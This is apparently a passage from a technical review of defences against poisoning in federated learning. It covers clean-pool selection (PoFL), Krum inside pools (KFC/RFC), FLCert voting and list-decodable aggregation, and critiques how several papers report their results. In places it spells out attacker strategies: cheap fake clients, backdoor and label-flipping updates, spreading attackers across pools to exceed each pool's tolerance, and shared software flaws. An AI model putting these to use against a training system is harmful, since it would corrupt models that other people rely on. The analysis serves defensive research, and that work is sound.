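A percentage is also a poor guide for a small consortium. If one of ten hospitals training a model is malicious, the fraction is already 10 per cent, but that hospital can infiltrate only one pool. At least one pool is certain to be clean as long as there are fewer malicious clients than pools. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such a group, because contracts bind its members and professionals maintain their software.

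Later estimates of the malicious fraction are higher. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 to 10 per cent as a practical range. For three pools of 25, the chance of a clean pool in one round falls from 99 to 20 per cent across that range, so PoFL could be fairly safe or nearly useless depending on which end is right. *XFED* (2026), which presents an attack by clients that do not collude, tests malicious fractions from 1 to 30 per cent.

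Chen and colleagues argue that random selection limits attackers. In their example, a server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, and an attacker would need to control 71 of the 100 to have a 99 per cent chance of getting at least four of its own picked. Defeating PoFL takes far fewer clients. If the ten selected clients formed two pools of five, an attacker controlling 10 of the 100 clients would infiltrate both pools in about 16 per cent of rounds.

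Their second example puts the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001 per cent. That is correct for one particular client with a one-in-ten chance of selection, but an attacker with ten clients needs only one of them to be selected in each round, which happens five times in a row about 13 per cent of the time.

They make a better case that an infiltrated pool does not necessarily ruin the model. In their tests, several attacks became weaker or visibly damaged the main task under practical conditions. They also argue that real attackers would not enlarge their updates, because this lowers main-task accuracy. The PoFL tests used enlarged updates. A more cautious attacker might therefore do less harm per pool, but its candidate would also be harder to reject.

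#### Fake clients and hijacked clients

Much of the disagreement over what fraction of clients an attacker can control comes from different assumptions about the attacker. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) divides the literature into work on hijacked clients, which make up less than 1 per cent of all clients, and work on fake clients, which make up more than 10 per cent. Hijacking means taking over a real participant's device. A fake client is just an account, and one computer can run many of them in phone emulators.

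They compare the costs for a system with 1,000 clients, assuming that control of a botnet device costs $1 and that one device in 100 has the target app. An attacker who wants to hijack 100 clients, or 10 per cent of the total, must buy control of 10,000 devices for $10,000. For $112, the attacker can instead add 112 fake clients to the 1,000 real ones and reach the same percentage.

Hijacked clients do more damage than fake ones because the attacker can use their real data to design its updates. In an image task where the server took the median of the updates, accuracy fell to 10.6 per cent when 20 per cent of clients were hijacked and to 32.8 per cent when 20 per cent were fake. Mozaffari and colleagues also tested a mixture, in which the attacker hijacks a few clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to its fake clients. With five hijacked and 244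 fake clients, this attack reduced accuracy to 11.5 per cent and cost $500, compared with $20,000 for the attack with hijacked clients alone.

For PoFL, the number of malicious clients matters more than their quality, because a single one can overwrite a plain average. At the same price, $112 buys enough fake clients to cut the chance of a clean pool among three pools of 25 to about 20 per cent per round. About $429 buys enough to make 30 per cent of clients malicious, and even with fifteen pools of five, there will then almost certainly be a round in 100 with no clean pool. The prices are assumptions, but the attack would be expensive only if they were far too low. In an open system, the attacker therefore largely determines p.

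Checking identities can prevent this. Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026), in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, simulated ten hospitals training a model to predict deaths in hospital. A trusted body, such as a licensing board, gave each hospital a digital credential, and a program on a blockchain rejected updates from anyone without one. This kept out every fake client and preserved the model's normal performance even when 60 per cent of the identities were fake. Without the check, every robust rule they tested failed once fake clients with flipped labels made up half the participants. The blockchain checks added about 1 per cent to training time on a local machine, although fees would make training on a public main network impractical.

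A credential shows only that a hospital is real, and Tertulino and colleagues found that checking credentials did not stop accredited hospitals that flipped their own labels. The check also creates a new central point of trust, since an attacker who controlled the issuer could place accredited clients in every pool. In their security argument, they explicitly assume that the issuer is honest and that the aggregator follows the protocol.

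### What can compromise every pool at once?

The formula treats each client's honesty as independent of the others', but one compromised app or software library can turn clients malicious in every pool at once. Suppose the malicious fraction is normally 0.1 per cent, but there is a 1 per cent chance that an attacker has compromised a shared library and controls 30 per cent of clients. The average fraction is then 0.4 per cent, for which the formula gives three pools of 25 a 0.09 per cent chance of having no clean pool. The true chance is 1 per cent, more than ten times higher, with almost all of it from the case where the library is compromised.

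Dependence can also help the defender. If all the malicious clients come from one region and pools are divided by region, those clients will all be in one pool and the other pools will be clean.

The same arithmetic applies to aggregators. Let each have a probability q of being malicious for reasons of its own, and let c be the probability of an event that compromises all of them. Then

P(all M aggregators malicious) = c + (1 − c) · q^M.

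If each aggregator is malicious with probability q = 1 per cent and there is no common cause, the probability that three aggregators are all malicious is one in a million. A one in 1,000 chance of a common cause that compromises every aggregator raises that probability to about one in 1,000, and adding twelve more aggregators hardly changes it.

#### One operator behind several servers

*Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) explains why separate servers rarely fail independently. A developer might rent machines from several cloud companies so that no one company controls them all. But the developer still administers every machine, so an attacker who steals the developer's credentials gains access to all the machines. Blockchain operators often rent their nodes from specialised providers, so a break-in at one provider could compromise a large share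 of the network. Servers that use the same protected hardware or run the same code can also share a flaw.

Independent organisations can run the aggregators, but this takes a lot of work. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, collects usage statistics through two servers and runs only one. The Internet Security Research Group, a public-benefit corporation, runs the other and has since offered to do the same for other organisations through a service called Divvi Up. Dauterman and colleagues report that even testing and debugging became difficult because the organisations had no common release process. Meta initially needed months to add a new advertiser to a similar two-party system.

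Shejwalkar and colleagues identify another link, between compromised clients and a compromised aggregator. They think an attacker with more than 10 per cent of clients is most plausibly someone like an insider at the company that makes the app, who could probably control the servers too. At large companies, then, when enough clients are malicious to defeat a clean-pool defence, the aggregator may be malicious as well.

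#### Shared software flaws

Federated learning software has had flaws that could affect many aggregators at once. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the dashboard of FLARE, the company's federated learning toolkit. An attacker could bypass the dashboard's access controls over the network without logging in, and might then alter data or run code. The flaw has a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and affects every version before 2.7.2. NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* describes a second flaw in the same versions, which might let an attacker run code on a machine by sending it a malicious message.

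FedML, another toolkit, has a similar weakness in its server component. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-5536* (2026), the flaw affects versions up to 0.8.9, an attacker can exploit it remotely, and the vendor did not respond to the report. The listing gave no fix and rated the flaw medium (6.9).

None of this shows that anyone has attacked a federated learning system in this way. The record for the FLARE dashboard listed no known exploitation on 29 April 2026. Operators who have updated the software or do not expose the dashboard to the network are much safer. But if all the pools run the same vulnerable version, one working attack could compromise every aggregator.

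Using different software for each pool reduces this risk, though less than one might expect. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced one unsafe way of handling network messages through several programs for running AI models, from Meta, NVIDIA and other developers. The programs had separate maintainers, but developers had copied code from one project to another, in some cases whole files. These were not federated learning systems, but the same kind of copying could happen in federated learning software.

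#### Pools that are separate only in name

PoFL borrowed its pools from Bitcoin, where mining has become concentrated. In a 2026 snapshot from Hashrate Index's *Top Bitcoin Mining Pools*, the three largest pools held 64 per cent of the network's computing power. b10c reports in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* that six pools mined 96 to 99 per cent of blocks.

Even these figures may overstate the number of independent operators. A mining pool sends its members a template, or draft, of the next block. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) compared these templates and treated close matches as a sign that one operator was behind several pools. In March 2025, five nominally separate pools, including AntPool and Poolin, sent out templates with the same error, which would have created more new coins than the rules allow. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends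 during forks* (b10c) concluded that a bug in AntPool's code probably caused the error, and that the error was further evidence of a shared operator.

The evidence shows that counting pool names can be a poor way to measure M. If one operator runs five of six pools, compromising two operators is enough to compromise all six. Concentration does not make a pool malicious, though, and federated learning pools may develop differently.

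Where anyone can open a pool, an attacker can also register its own, crowding out the existing pools without infiltrating them. Suppose there are three clean pools, an attacker registers 27 more, and the system draws three of the 30 at random for each round. The draw then contains no clean pool 72 per cent of the time. If all 30 compete in every round instead, the clean pools are always present, but the attacker wins nine rounds in ten when the candidates are evenly matched. Credentials could limit such registrations, provided that the issuer checks who owns and operates each aggregator, since one company may hold valid credentials for five pools.

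## What can replace the clean pool when every pool contains an attacker?

PoFL can only choose among finished models, so it has no sound candidate once every pool has averaged in a malicious update. The obvious fix is to stop malicious updates inside each pool. If each honest aggregator replaces the plain average with a robust rule, a pool with a few malicious clients can still produce a sound candidate, so the defence no longer needs a clean pool. García-Márquez and colleagues first tried this with a rule called Krum.

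### How Krum picks an update

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, designed Krum for training across many machines, some of which may be "Byzantine", the usual word for participants that can behave in any way at all. Krum does not blend the updates. It picks one of them and discards the rest. Given n updates V₁ to Vₙ and a tolerance f, the aggregator gives each update a score,

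s(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ closest to Vᵢ,

and takes the update with the lowest score. The squared distance ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² is the difference between two updates in each weight, squared and added up over all the weights.

Suppose the model has a single weight, five clients return 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 9, and f = 1. Each score then covers 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 neighbours.

| Update | Two nearest | Score |
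|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.1 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 |
| 9 | 1.4 and 1.2 | 57.76 + 60.84 = 118.60 |

Krum picks 1.1, whereas a plain average would give 2.74. If three clients are malicious and the values are 1.0, 1.1, 9, 9 and 9, Krum picks 9, because each 9 has two neighbours at distance zero and so scores 0, while 1.1 scores 62.42 and 1.0 scores 64.01.

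The guarantee requires n to be at least 2f + 3, so five clients can tolerate one attacker and 25 can tolerate eleven. There are enough other honest updates to fill an honest update's list of n − f − 2 neighbours, so distances between honest updates limit its score. A malicious update can be selected only if its score is at least as low. Even if f of its neighbours are also malicious, the other n − 2f − 2 are honest, and the condition makes that number at least one. A selected malicious update must therefore lie fairly close to some honest update.

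"Fairly close" is enough for a proof only under further conditions. Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest clients' updates are independent and come from one distribution centred on the true gradient g, the direction in which the model should move. They also need

η(n, f) · √d · σ < ‖g‖, with η(n, f) = √(2 · (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2))).

Here √d · σ is the typical distance between an honest update and g. For 25 clients and f = 1, η is about 7.2, so an honest client's typical error must be below 14 per cent of the gradient's length. For f = 11, η is about 59 and the limit falls to 1.7 per cent. Tolerating more attackers therefore requires much closer agreement among the honest clients. The condition also gets harder to meet late in training, because the gradient shrinks while the noise does not. Larger batches per client reduce the noise, but non-IID data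 violate the assumption that clients' data share a common distribution.

### Bulyan and the geometric median

A distance over the whole model can hide a large change in one weight. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million weights, their squared distance is 100, and moving a single weight by 5 adds only 25. *FLEX-Clash*, a public library of attacks and defences for federated learning, describes Bulyan as addressing this weakness by following a Krum-style selection with a trimmed mean of each weight.

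García-Márquez and colleagues used the *FLEX-Clash* library in their 2026 experiments, but the "Bulyan" in their paper is simpler than the library's version. It averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores, without trimming individual weights. The library lists this procedure as MultiKrum.

Their "geometric median" also differs from the usual one. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The paper's formula picks the submitted update with the smallest total *squared* distance to the others, a rule that Blanchard and colleagues considered and rejected. Squaring gives remote values so much weight that one attacker can move the average far from the honest updates, and a second can submit a value at that average and be selected. If three honest clients return 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and two malicious ones return 100.7 and 26, the average of all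 five is 26, and the rule picks 26. The true geometric median of these numbers is 1.2. A single attacker cannot do this, so a test with one malicious client per pool would not reveal the problem.

### Krum inside every pool

García-Márquez and colleagues proposed Krum Federated Chain (KFC) in 2025. It keeps PoFL's contest but has each aggregator apply Krum to its own clients' updates. Their 2026 design, Resilient Federated Chain (RFC), makes both the aggregation rule and the selection score adjustable. RFC is equivalent to PoFL when the rule is FedAvg and the score is accuracy.

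The score doesn't have to be something a model could train on directly. A network could use the F1-score when one class is rare, or a score that rewards fairness between groups.

The table shows final results with at least one malicious client in every pool and selection by loss. "Krum alone" is one server applying Krum to all the clients. (PoFL's accuracy under the same label flipping was 0.51, 0.16, 0.79 and 0.94.)

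| Images | Label flipping, Krum alone | Label flipping, Krum in pools | Backdoor, Krum alone (main task / backdoor) | Backdoor, Krum in pools (main task / backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-S | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.89 / 0.78 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.58 | 0.80 / 0.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.72 |
| EMNIST | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.97 / 0.78 |

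Krum restores most of the accuracy that PoFL loses under label flipping. On CIFAR-10, it raises accuracy from 0.16 to 0.84. Most of the remaining gap to PoFL's unattacked accuracy of 0.96 comes from Krum itself, which lowers accuracy even without an attack.

But Krum achieves almost all of this without pools. On CIFAR-10 the pools add nothing. On Fashion-MNIST they add four points with selection by loss but none with selection by accuracy, where Krum finishes at 0.86 with or without them. The five-point gain on CelebA-S shrinks to two when results are averaged over the last ten rounds.

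The small gains that remain seem to come from picking the best of several candidates rather than from defence. On Fashion-MNIST, Krum in pools beats Krum alone even when nobody attacks, with an accuracy of 0.88 against 0.86. Krum alone installs the most central client's model, while the pooled version first compares a few such models on validation data. This comparison improves the loss more than the accuracy. Under label flipping on Fashion-MNIST, the loss is 0.57 with pools and 1.69 without, so the pooled model is less confident when it is wrong.

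Pools also don't help every rule. On CIFAR-10, García-Márquez and colleagues' version of Bulyan scores 0.81 alone and 0.80 in pools without an attack, and 0.83 alone and 0.80 in pools when every pool contains label flippers. These results are a counterexample to their claim that RFC consistently outperforms the original rules, even without an attack.

Pools do save computation. Krum compares every pair of updates, so 75 clients require 2,775 comparisons on one server but only 900 in three pools of 25. Pools can also protect the model when attackers are concentrated. If two pools of 25 were entirely malicious and the third were clean, 50 of the 75 clients would be malicious. Krum on a single server would fail against that majority, while the pooled system would still have one good candidate to choose.

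That benefit vanishes when the attacker chooses where to place its clients. A single server with 75 clients can set f as high as 36, so its guarantee covers 36 malicious clients. Three pools of 25 can each set f to at most 11, so an attacker who places 12 malicious clients in each pool, also 36 in total, exceeds the tolerance of all three.

### A defence against "any configuration"?

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, KFC is valid against "any configuration" of the attacks considered, even when all miners are compromised. The experiments cover a much narrower case, in which every miner is honest and applies Krum correctly, Krum's tolerance is one by default, and each pool contains exactly one malicious client. With a tolerance of one, Krum's guarantee covers at most one attacker.

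The claim cannot be true as worded, because the values 1.0, 1.1, 9, 9 and 9 defeat Krum. If every pool looks like that, every candidate is bad and the selection step fails as it did in PoFL.

García-Márquez and colleagues are more careful about this in their 2026 paper, stating that they ensure only that at least one pool satisfies the rule's conditions, not that any given pool does. PoFL needs a pool with no attackers, while RFC needs one with few.

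This is a real improvement, and the arithmetic of random placement shows how large it can be. If each client is malicious with probability p and a pool has s clients, the pool stays within tolerance with probability

Σ C(s, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(s − k), summed from k = 0 to f,

where C(s, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from s. The table gives the chance that three pools of 25 include at least one suitable pool in every one of 100 rounds, with new random pools each time.

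| Malicious clients | Pool with no attacker | Pool with at most 1 | Pool with at most 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33% | 99.8% | over 99.999% |
| 5% | under 0.001% | 0.9% | over 99.999% |
| 10% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | over 99.999% |
| 30% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 99.1% |

A tolerance of one, the KFC default, makes a large difference when 1 per cent of clients are malicious but hardly any when 10 per cent are. A tolerance of eleven would handle far more malicious clients, but at that setting Krum's proof requires honest clients to agree to within 1.7 per cent.

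One suitable pool is not quite enough either, because its candidate must still win. If 30 per cent of clients are malicious and each pool can tolerate eleven of them, about 13 rounds in 100 would include at least one pool over its limit. A backdoored candidate from that pool could outscore the good ones, as it could in PoFL.

Robust rules also work better with larger pools, whereas PoFL benefits from small ones because they are more likely to be clean. Krum needs an honest majority, with some margin. When 30 per cent of clients are malicious, 47 per cent of five-client pools contain more than the one attacker Krum can tolerate, but only 4 per cent of 25-client pools contain more than the eleven it can tolerate at that size.

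Krum can still pick an honest update when the number of attackers exceeds f. Take a pool of 25 with f = 1, in which 13 honest clients return values near 1 and 12 malicious ones return 9. Each update is scored on its squared distances to its 25 − 1 − 2 = 22 nearest neighbours, and Krum picks the lowest score. An honest update has 12 honest neighbours and 10 malicious ones, so it scores about 10 × 64 = 640. A malicious update has 11 of each and scores about 704, so Krum picks an honest value. If one more of the 25 clients is malicious, the scores swap and Krum picks a malicious value. Crude attackers therefore need a majority of the pool, whatever f is. When the number of attackers is between f and a majority, the danger comes from malicious updates that stay close to the honest ones, which neither paper tests.

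Both papers use an attack that Krum is unusually good at stopping. The malicious clients enlarge their updates to dominate an average. In a pool of 25, this multiplies the attacker's change by 25 and its squared length by 625, so it stands out to any rule based on distance. Enlargement is also pointless against Krum, which selects one update and applies it whole. García-Márquez and colleagues assume their attacker fully knows the aggregation rule, but an attacker who did would not enlarge its updates this way.

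Results against such standard attacks warrant caution anyway, because popular defences and popular attacks both performed worse in Dao and colleagues' benchmark than originally reported.

### Did the backdoor fail?

With Krum in every pool, the EMNIST model gives the attacker's label on 78 per cent of the backdoor test, if the reported figure means what it appears to mean, which would make this a very poor defence. García-Márquez and colleagues nevertheless judge that RFC neutralised the attack, because the average backdoor loss is about 12. They again attribute the high loss to the model giving the attacker's label with little confidence, and suggest that a confidence threshold could screen out such predictions.

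If the loss is cross-entropy (−ln q for a label with probability q), this explanation fails here as it did before, because the loss cannot exceed ln 10, or about 2.3, on an image where the model ranks the attacker's label first among ten. The 78 per cent of images that count as successes can therefore contribute at most 0.78 × 2.3 = 1.8 to the average of 12.06. The other 22 per cent must supply the remaining 10.3, which is about 47 per image. At a loss of 47, the model gives the attacker's label a probability of roughly 5 in 10²¹, so it is almost certain of a different answer on those images rather than unsure.

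A mixed test set would explain both figures. Suppose a share t of the test images carries the trigger and counts as a success when the model gives the attacker's label, while the rest are ordinary images that count when the model is right. A model that ignores the trigger would succeed on nearly all the ordinary images and on the tenth or so of triggered images that belong to the attacker's class anyway. If A is its main-task accuracy, the reported figure would be

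backdoor accuracy = (1 − t) · A + 0.1 · t.

For Krum in pools on EMNIST, A is 0.97 and the reported figure is 0.78, which gives t = 0.22. The other robust methods in the same test, with and without pools, give values of t between 0.20 and 0.23. The formula also fits PoFL, where the attack succeeds. A model that has learned the trigger should score well on both kinds of image, and PoFL's reported backdoor accuracy is 0.98. The huge loss is also expected, because a good model that ignores the trigger gives the true digit nearly all the probability and the attacker's label almost none.

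This reading remains an inference. The implied share is about 0.3 on CIFAR-10 but 0.16 to 0.19 on Fashion-MNIST, with no obvious reason for the difference. The paper says only that it applies the same measures to the attacker's task as to the main one. The public description of the *FLEX-Clash* library lists its attacks and defences but does not define backdoor accuracy, so it does not settle what was measured.

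The 2025 results support the same conclusion more directly, with García-Márquez and colleagues reporting backdoor accuracy near 0.1, which is chance level, for KFC with an attacker in every pool. In the 2026 tests on EMNIST, replacing FedAvg with Krum inside the pools lowers backdoor accuracy from 0.98 to 0.78 and raises the backdoor loss from 0.09 to 12.06. Krum therefore probably stopped this backdoor, although not for the reason the paper gives. The absolute figure of 0.78 should not be taken as the share of triggered inputs that fool the model. A confidence threshold would not add the protection the paper predicts.

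### Voting instead of selecting

Every design so far ends a round by installing one candidate, so a single mistaken choice reaches all the clients. *FLCert* (2022) avoids this choice by dividing the clients into N groups, training a separate model in each, and keeping all N models. Each model votes on the label for an input, and the label with the most votes becomes the prediction.

In one version, *FLCert-D*, every client belongs to exactly one group. A malicious client can then change at most one vote, by taking it from the leading label and giving it to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. So m malicious clients cannot change the answer on an input if

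votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > 2m.

If fifteen groups would vote 12 to 3 without an attack, the lead is 9 and the answer is safe against any four malicious clients. If all fifteen would agree, it is safe against any seven. In the other version, *FLCert-P*, each group is a random sample of k clients from the whole population, so one malicious client may be in several groups or in none.

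Where it applies, the guarantee is stronger than anything PoFL or RFC offers. It holds for every poisoning method, including a backdoor with an unknown trigger, and needs no validation set. Unlike Krum's proof, it does not require honest updates to resemble one another. Because no group ever starts a round from another group's model, a backdoor in one group does not spread to the others.

*FLCert* also needs many more clean groups than PoFL. PoFL can in principle survive with one clean pool out of fifteen, but a vote among fifteen groups needs at least eight clean ones to guarantee an honest majority. With random groups of five clients, there is a 99 per cent chance of at least eight clean groups only if no more than about 5 per cent of clients are malicious. The comparable limit for PoFL over 100 rounds was about 14 per cent. In return, *FLCert* gives a firmer result, but it offers no guarantee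 when every group contains an attacker.

#### A test with attackers in every group

A defense can combine the two ideas by using a robust rule inside each group and a vote between groups. In *When to Intervene?*, Zheng and Chen (2026) tested this combination in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation. They split 30 clients into five groups of six, with two malicious clients in each group. Each group trained its own model, and the five models voted on every action.

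The tasks were three standard simulations: landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), swinging up a jointed arm (Acrobot) and balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole). The malicious clients interfered with only a small share of the situations they encountered, about 6 per cent on LunarLander, and kept their updates at a normal size. The table shows the damage, which is the score without the attack minus the score with it. The first number in each cell is for a single group of 30 and the second is for five groups of six. FedPG-BR discards updates far from a robust reference and averages the rest.

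| Rule | LunarLander | Acrobot | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −57 / 80 | 351 / 121 | 2 / 3 |
| FedPG-BR | 288 / 219 | 71 / 195 | 114 / 111 |
| Median | 434 / 176 | 285 / 151 | 43 / 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 193 / 174 | 313 / 324 | 6 / 66 |

Grouping reduced the damage in seven of the twelve comparisons and increased it in five. It helped the median on all three tasks, but even then the grouped system was far from safe. The damage on LunarLander was still 176 points, and a score of 200 counts as solving that task.

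The differences are uncertain because each result averages only three runs. On CartPole, the grouped trimmed mean's average damage was 66, but the individual runs gave 0, 184 and 15. The negative figure for FedAvg means that the attacked model did better than the unattacked one, more likely because runs vary than because the attack helped.

The robust rules were also at a disadvantage. The grouped trimmed mean discarded one value at each end, although each group had two attackers. Discarding two at each end would have left only two of the six values to average. Krum, which the study did not test, needs at least seven clients to tolerate two attackers. The even spread of attackers was the worst case for voting. If all ten had been in two groups, the other three groups would have been clean and could have outvoted them.

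Zheng and Chen then tried to identify malicious clients from their behaviour over time, using the grouped LunarLander system with FedPG-BR. Checking the direction of each update rejected only about a third of the malicious updates. A second method, which accumulated evidence over many rounds, rejected about 98 per cent of them. But it also rejected 23 to 32 per cent of honest updates, and damage in the worst of the three runs was still 82 points. Even without an attack, the second method reduced the score to 89 per cent of normal.

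These results do not carry over directly to image classification, because in reinforcement learning a slightly altered model takes different actions and so encounters different situations, and small manipulations can build on one another. The results still show that a vote between groups adds little assurance when every group contains an attacker and is too small for its robust rule.

### When most clients are malicious

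Krum, the median and voting all rely on some kind of honest majority, as must any rule that gives only one answer. In the earlier example of 1.0, 1.1, 9, 9 and 9, an aggregator that knows only these numbers cannot tell whether three attackers submitted 9 or two attackers submitted values near 1.

List-decodable learning deals with this by returning several answers, at least one of which should be good. For these five values, the list might be 1.05 and 9. If a fraction α of the clients is honest, attackers can make the clients look like roughly 1/α groups of equal size, each with its own plausible answer, so the list must grow as the honest share falls. With a fifth of the clients honest, the list needs about five entries.

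LiDFL, a 2025 design, applies the idea to federated learning. The server maintains a list of models, at least one of which is guaranteed to perform well under assumptions about the loss function. This guarantee does not require an honest majority of clients, which makes LiDFL the only design here meant for malicious majorities. It still assumes an honest server, because a malicious one could leave the good model off the list.

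Somebody then has to pick a model from the list. Against label flipping, a small set of trustworthy test data is enough, since a model that mislabels ordinary images will score badly. But a backdoored model may score as well as the good one, and PoFL's validation contest could not reliably choose between them for the same reason.

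## How much main-task accuracy does robust aggregation cost?

Krum can stop label flippers from ruining a model, but it also lowers accuracy when every client is honest. Operators rarely know whether they are under attack, so they accept this drop in accuracy in every round. García-Márquez and colleagues measured the drop by running RFC, their pooled design with robust rules, without any malicious clients. The table shows main-task accuracy in the last of 100 rounds, with the network selecting pools by loss. "Bulyan" is again their simplified version, an average of five updates.

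| Images | FedAvg | PoFL | Krum alone | Krum in pools | "Bulyan" alone | "Bulyan" in pools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-S | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| EMNIST | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

On CIFAR-10, Krum in pools is 13 points less accurate than FedAvg. The error rate rises about fivefold, from 3 to 16 per cent. On EMNIST, accuracy drops by only one or two points, but this doubles or triples a very low error rate.

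The accuracy loss on CelebA-S is less certain. A single server has no pools to select from, so its results should be the same whether the network selects by loss or by accuracy. On the other three collections, the two sets of results agree to within 0.01. On CelebA-S, the robust rules score 0.91 or 0.92 in one set and 0.86 to 0.88 in the other, and García-Márquez and colleagues do not explain the difference. Robust aggregation on a single server therefore lowers accuracy by one or two percentage points in the first set and by four to six in the second.

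The CIFAR-10 result is not the only counterexample to their claim that RFC consistently outperforms the plain rules. Three robust rules, four image collections and two ways of selecting a pool give 24 comparisons of final accuracy. RFC is better in 11, equal in 10 and worse in 3. The claim fits the loss figures better. When the network selects by loss, RFC's final loss is lower in 10 of 12 comparisons and equal in the other 2.

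Whether robust aggregation is worth the lost accuracy depends on how likely an attack is. On CIFAR-10, accuracy is 0.12 lower with Krum in pools than with PoFL when nobody attacks, but 0.68 higher when label flippers infiltrate every pool. Krum in pools therefore has higher expected accuracy if the chance of such an attack is above 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.68), or 15 per cent. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 5 per cent for CelebA-S and 40 per cent for EMNIST. These thresholds are too high wherever a collapsed model would be dangerous, and the calculation leaves out backdoors.

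### Why accuracy falls

Selecting one pool and discarding the others' work accounts for little of the accuracy loss. PoFL does this too, and its accuracy stays within a point of FedAvg's. Replacing the average inside each pool with Krum lowers accuracy by another 12 points on CIFAR-10.

One reason is that Krum uses so little of the round's training. The 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are divided evenly among 200 clients, so each client has 250. With 75 clients in a round, FedAvg combines training on 18,750 images, while Krum installs one client's model, trained with ten passes over its own 250 images. If the clients' errors are independent, averaging 75 updates makes the error about 8.7 times smaller. Non-IID data cannot be the main cause here, because García-Márquez and colleagues distributed the images uniformly.

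Averaging five updates, as "Bulyan" does, gives higher accuracy than Krum on Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, but three points lower on CIFAR-10. This suggests that discarding updates is not the whole explanation for the lost accuracy. The paper gives no reason for the CIFAR-10 result.

#### An honest client that looks like an attacker

Non-IID data add a second problem, because an honest client with unusual data can send an unusual update. Suppose ten hospitals train a model in which one weight, initially 0, controls the model's response to a rare disease. Nine hospitals have no cases and return the weight unchanged. The tenth specialises in the disease and returns a value of 1 in every round.

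FedAvg with equal shares moves the weight to 1 − 0.9ᵗ after t rounds, which is 0.1 after one round, 0.65 after ten and 0.88 after twenty. The median returns 0 every round, as do Krum and the trimmed mean with a tolerance of one, so the model never learns to recognise the disease under any of these rules. A malicious hospital could return the same value as the specialist to plant a backdoor. The aggregator would then receive the same ten numbers, so no rule that uses only those numbers could accept the specialist and reject the attacker.

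If the disease appears in 1 per cent of test cases, a model that misses all of those cases loses only one percentage point of main-task accuracy.

A robust rule can even do worse than a plain average during an attack. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* proves this for attackers who only corrupt their labels, when client data differ enough. FedAvg did collapse under label flipping in the RFC tests, but those attackers also enlarged their updates, so the proof does not cover them.

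### What it costs to tolerate more attackers

Yang, Shi and Li (2025) proved in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* that, when there are no attackers, a robust rule's worst-case error grows with the number of attackers it can tolerate. This happens for the same reason as in the hospital example.

Researchers often define an aggregation rule's robustness with a number κ, where smaller is better. For every choice of n − f of the n updates, the squared distance between the rule's output and the average of those updates must be at most κ times their variance (their mean squared distance from that average). If n − f updates are identical, their variance is zero, so the rule must return exactly that value.

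Now suppose that every client is honest, f of them return 1, and the other n − f return 0. The rule must return 0, although the true average is f/n. The squared error is (f/n)² and the variance of all n updates is (f/n)(1 − f/n), so

squared error / variance = f / (n − f).

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, give the same expression as Yang and colleagues' lower bound on the worst case. For the ten hospitals and a tolerance of one, it is 1/9. For a pool of 25, it is 1/24 with a tolerance of one and 11/14 with a tolerance of eleven. The square roots of these last two values show that, in the pool of 25, the output can miss the average by at least 20 per cent of the clients' typical spread with a tolerance of one and 89 per cent with a tolerance of eleven.

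The trimmed mean matches this bound exactly. Krum does worse because it always returns a single update. If all the updates are equally far from their average, the squared error equals the variance whichever one Krum picks, so the ratio is 1 even with a tolerance of one. Lowering the tolerance therefore cannot recover the accuracy Krum loses by discarding updates.

#### Guessing the number of attackers

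A defender has to set f without knowing m, the actual number of malicious clients. Chen, Zhang and Huang extend the bound to cover both numbers. If f is at least m and both are below n/2, then

κ ≥ f / (n − m − f).

The m appears because attackers can also return 0, which makes the majority look larger. The f honest clients that return 1 then make up a larger share of the honest clients, so ignoring them causes a larger error.

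Chen, Zhang and Huang also construct a rule whose κ is at most 84 times this bound. The formula therefore describes how the best achievable error grows, but the factor of 84 leaves the size of that error very uncertain.

The error carries over to the trained model. Let G² bound the variance of the honest clients' gradients. Under standard assumptions about the smoothness and shape of the loss, there are tasks on which the final loss stays above its minimum by at least

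f · G² / (2μ(n − m − f)),

where μ describes how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. Further training does not remove this gap. It disappears if all honest clients have the same gradient, since G is then zero.

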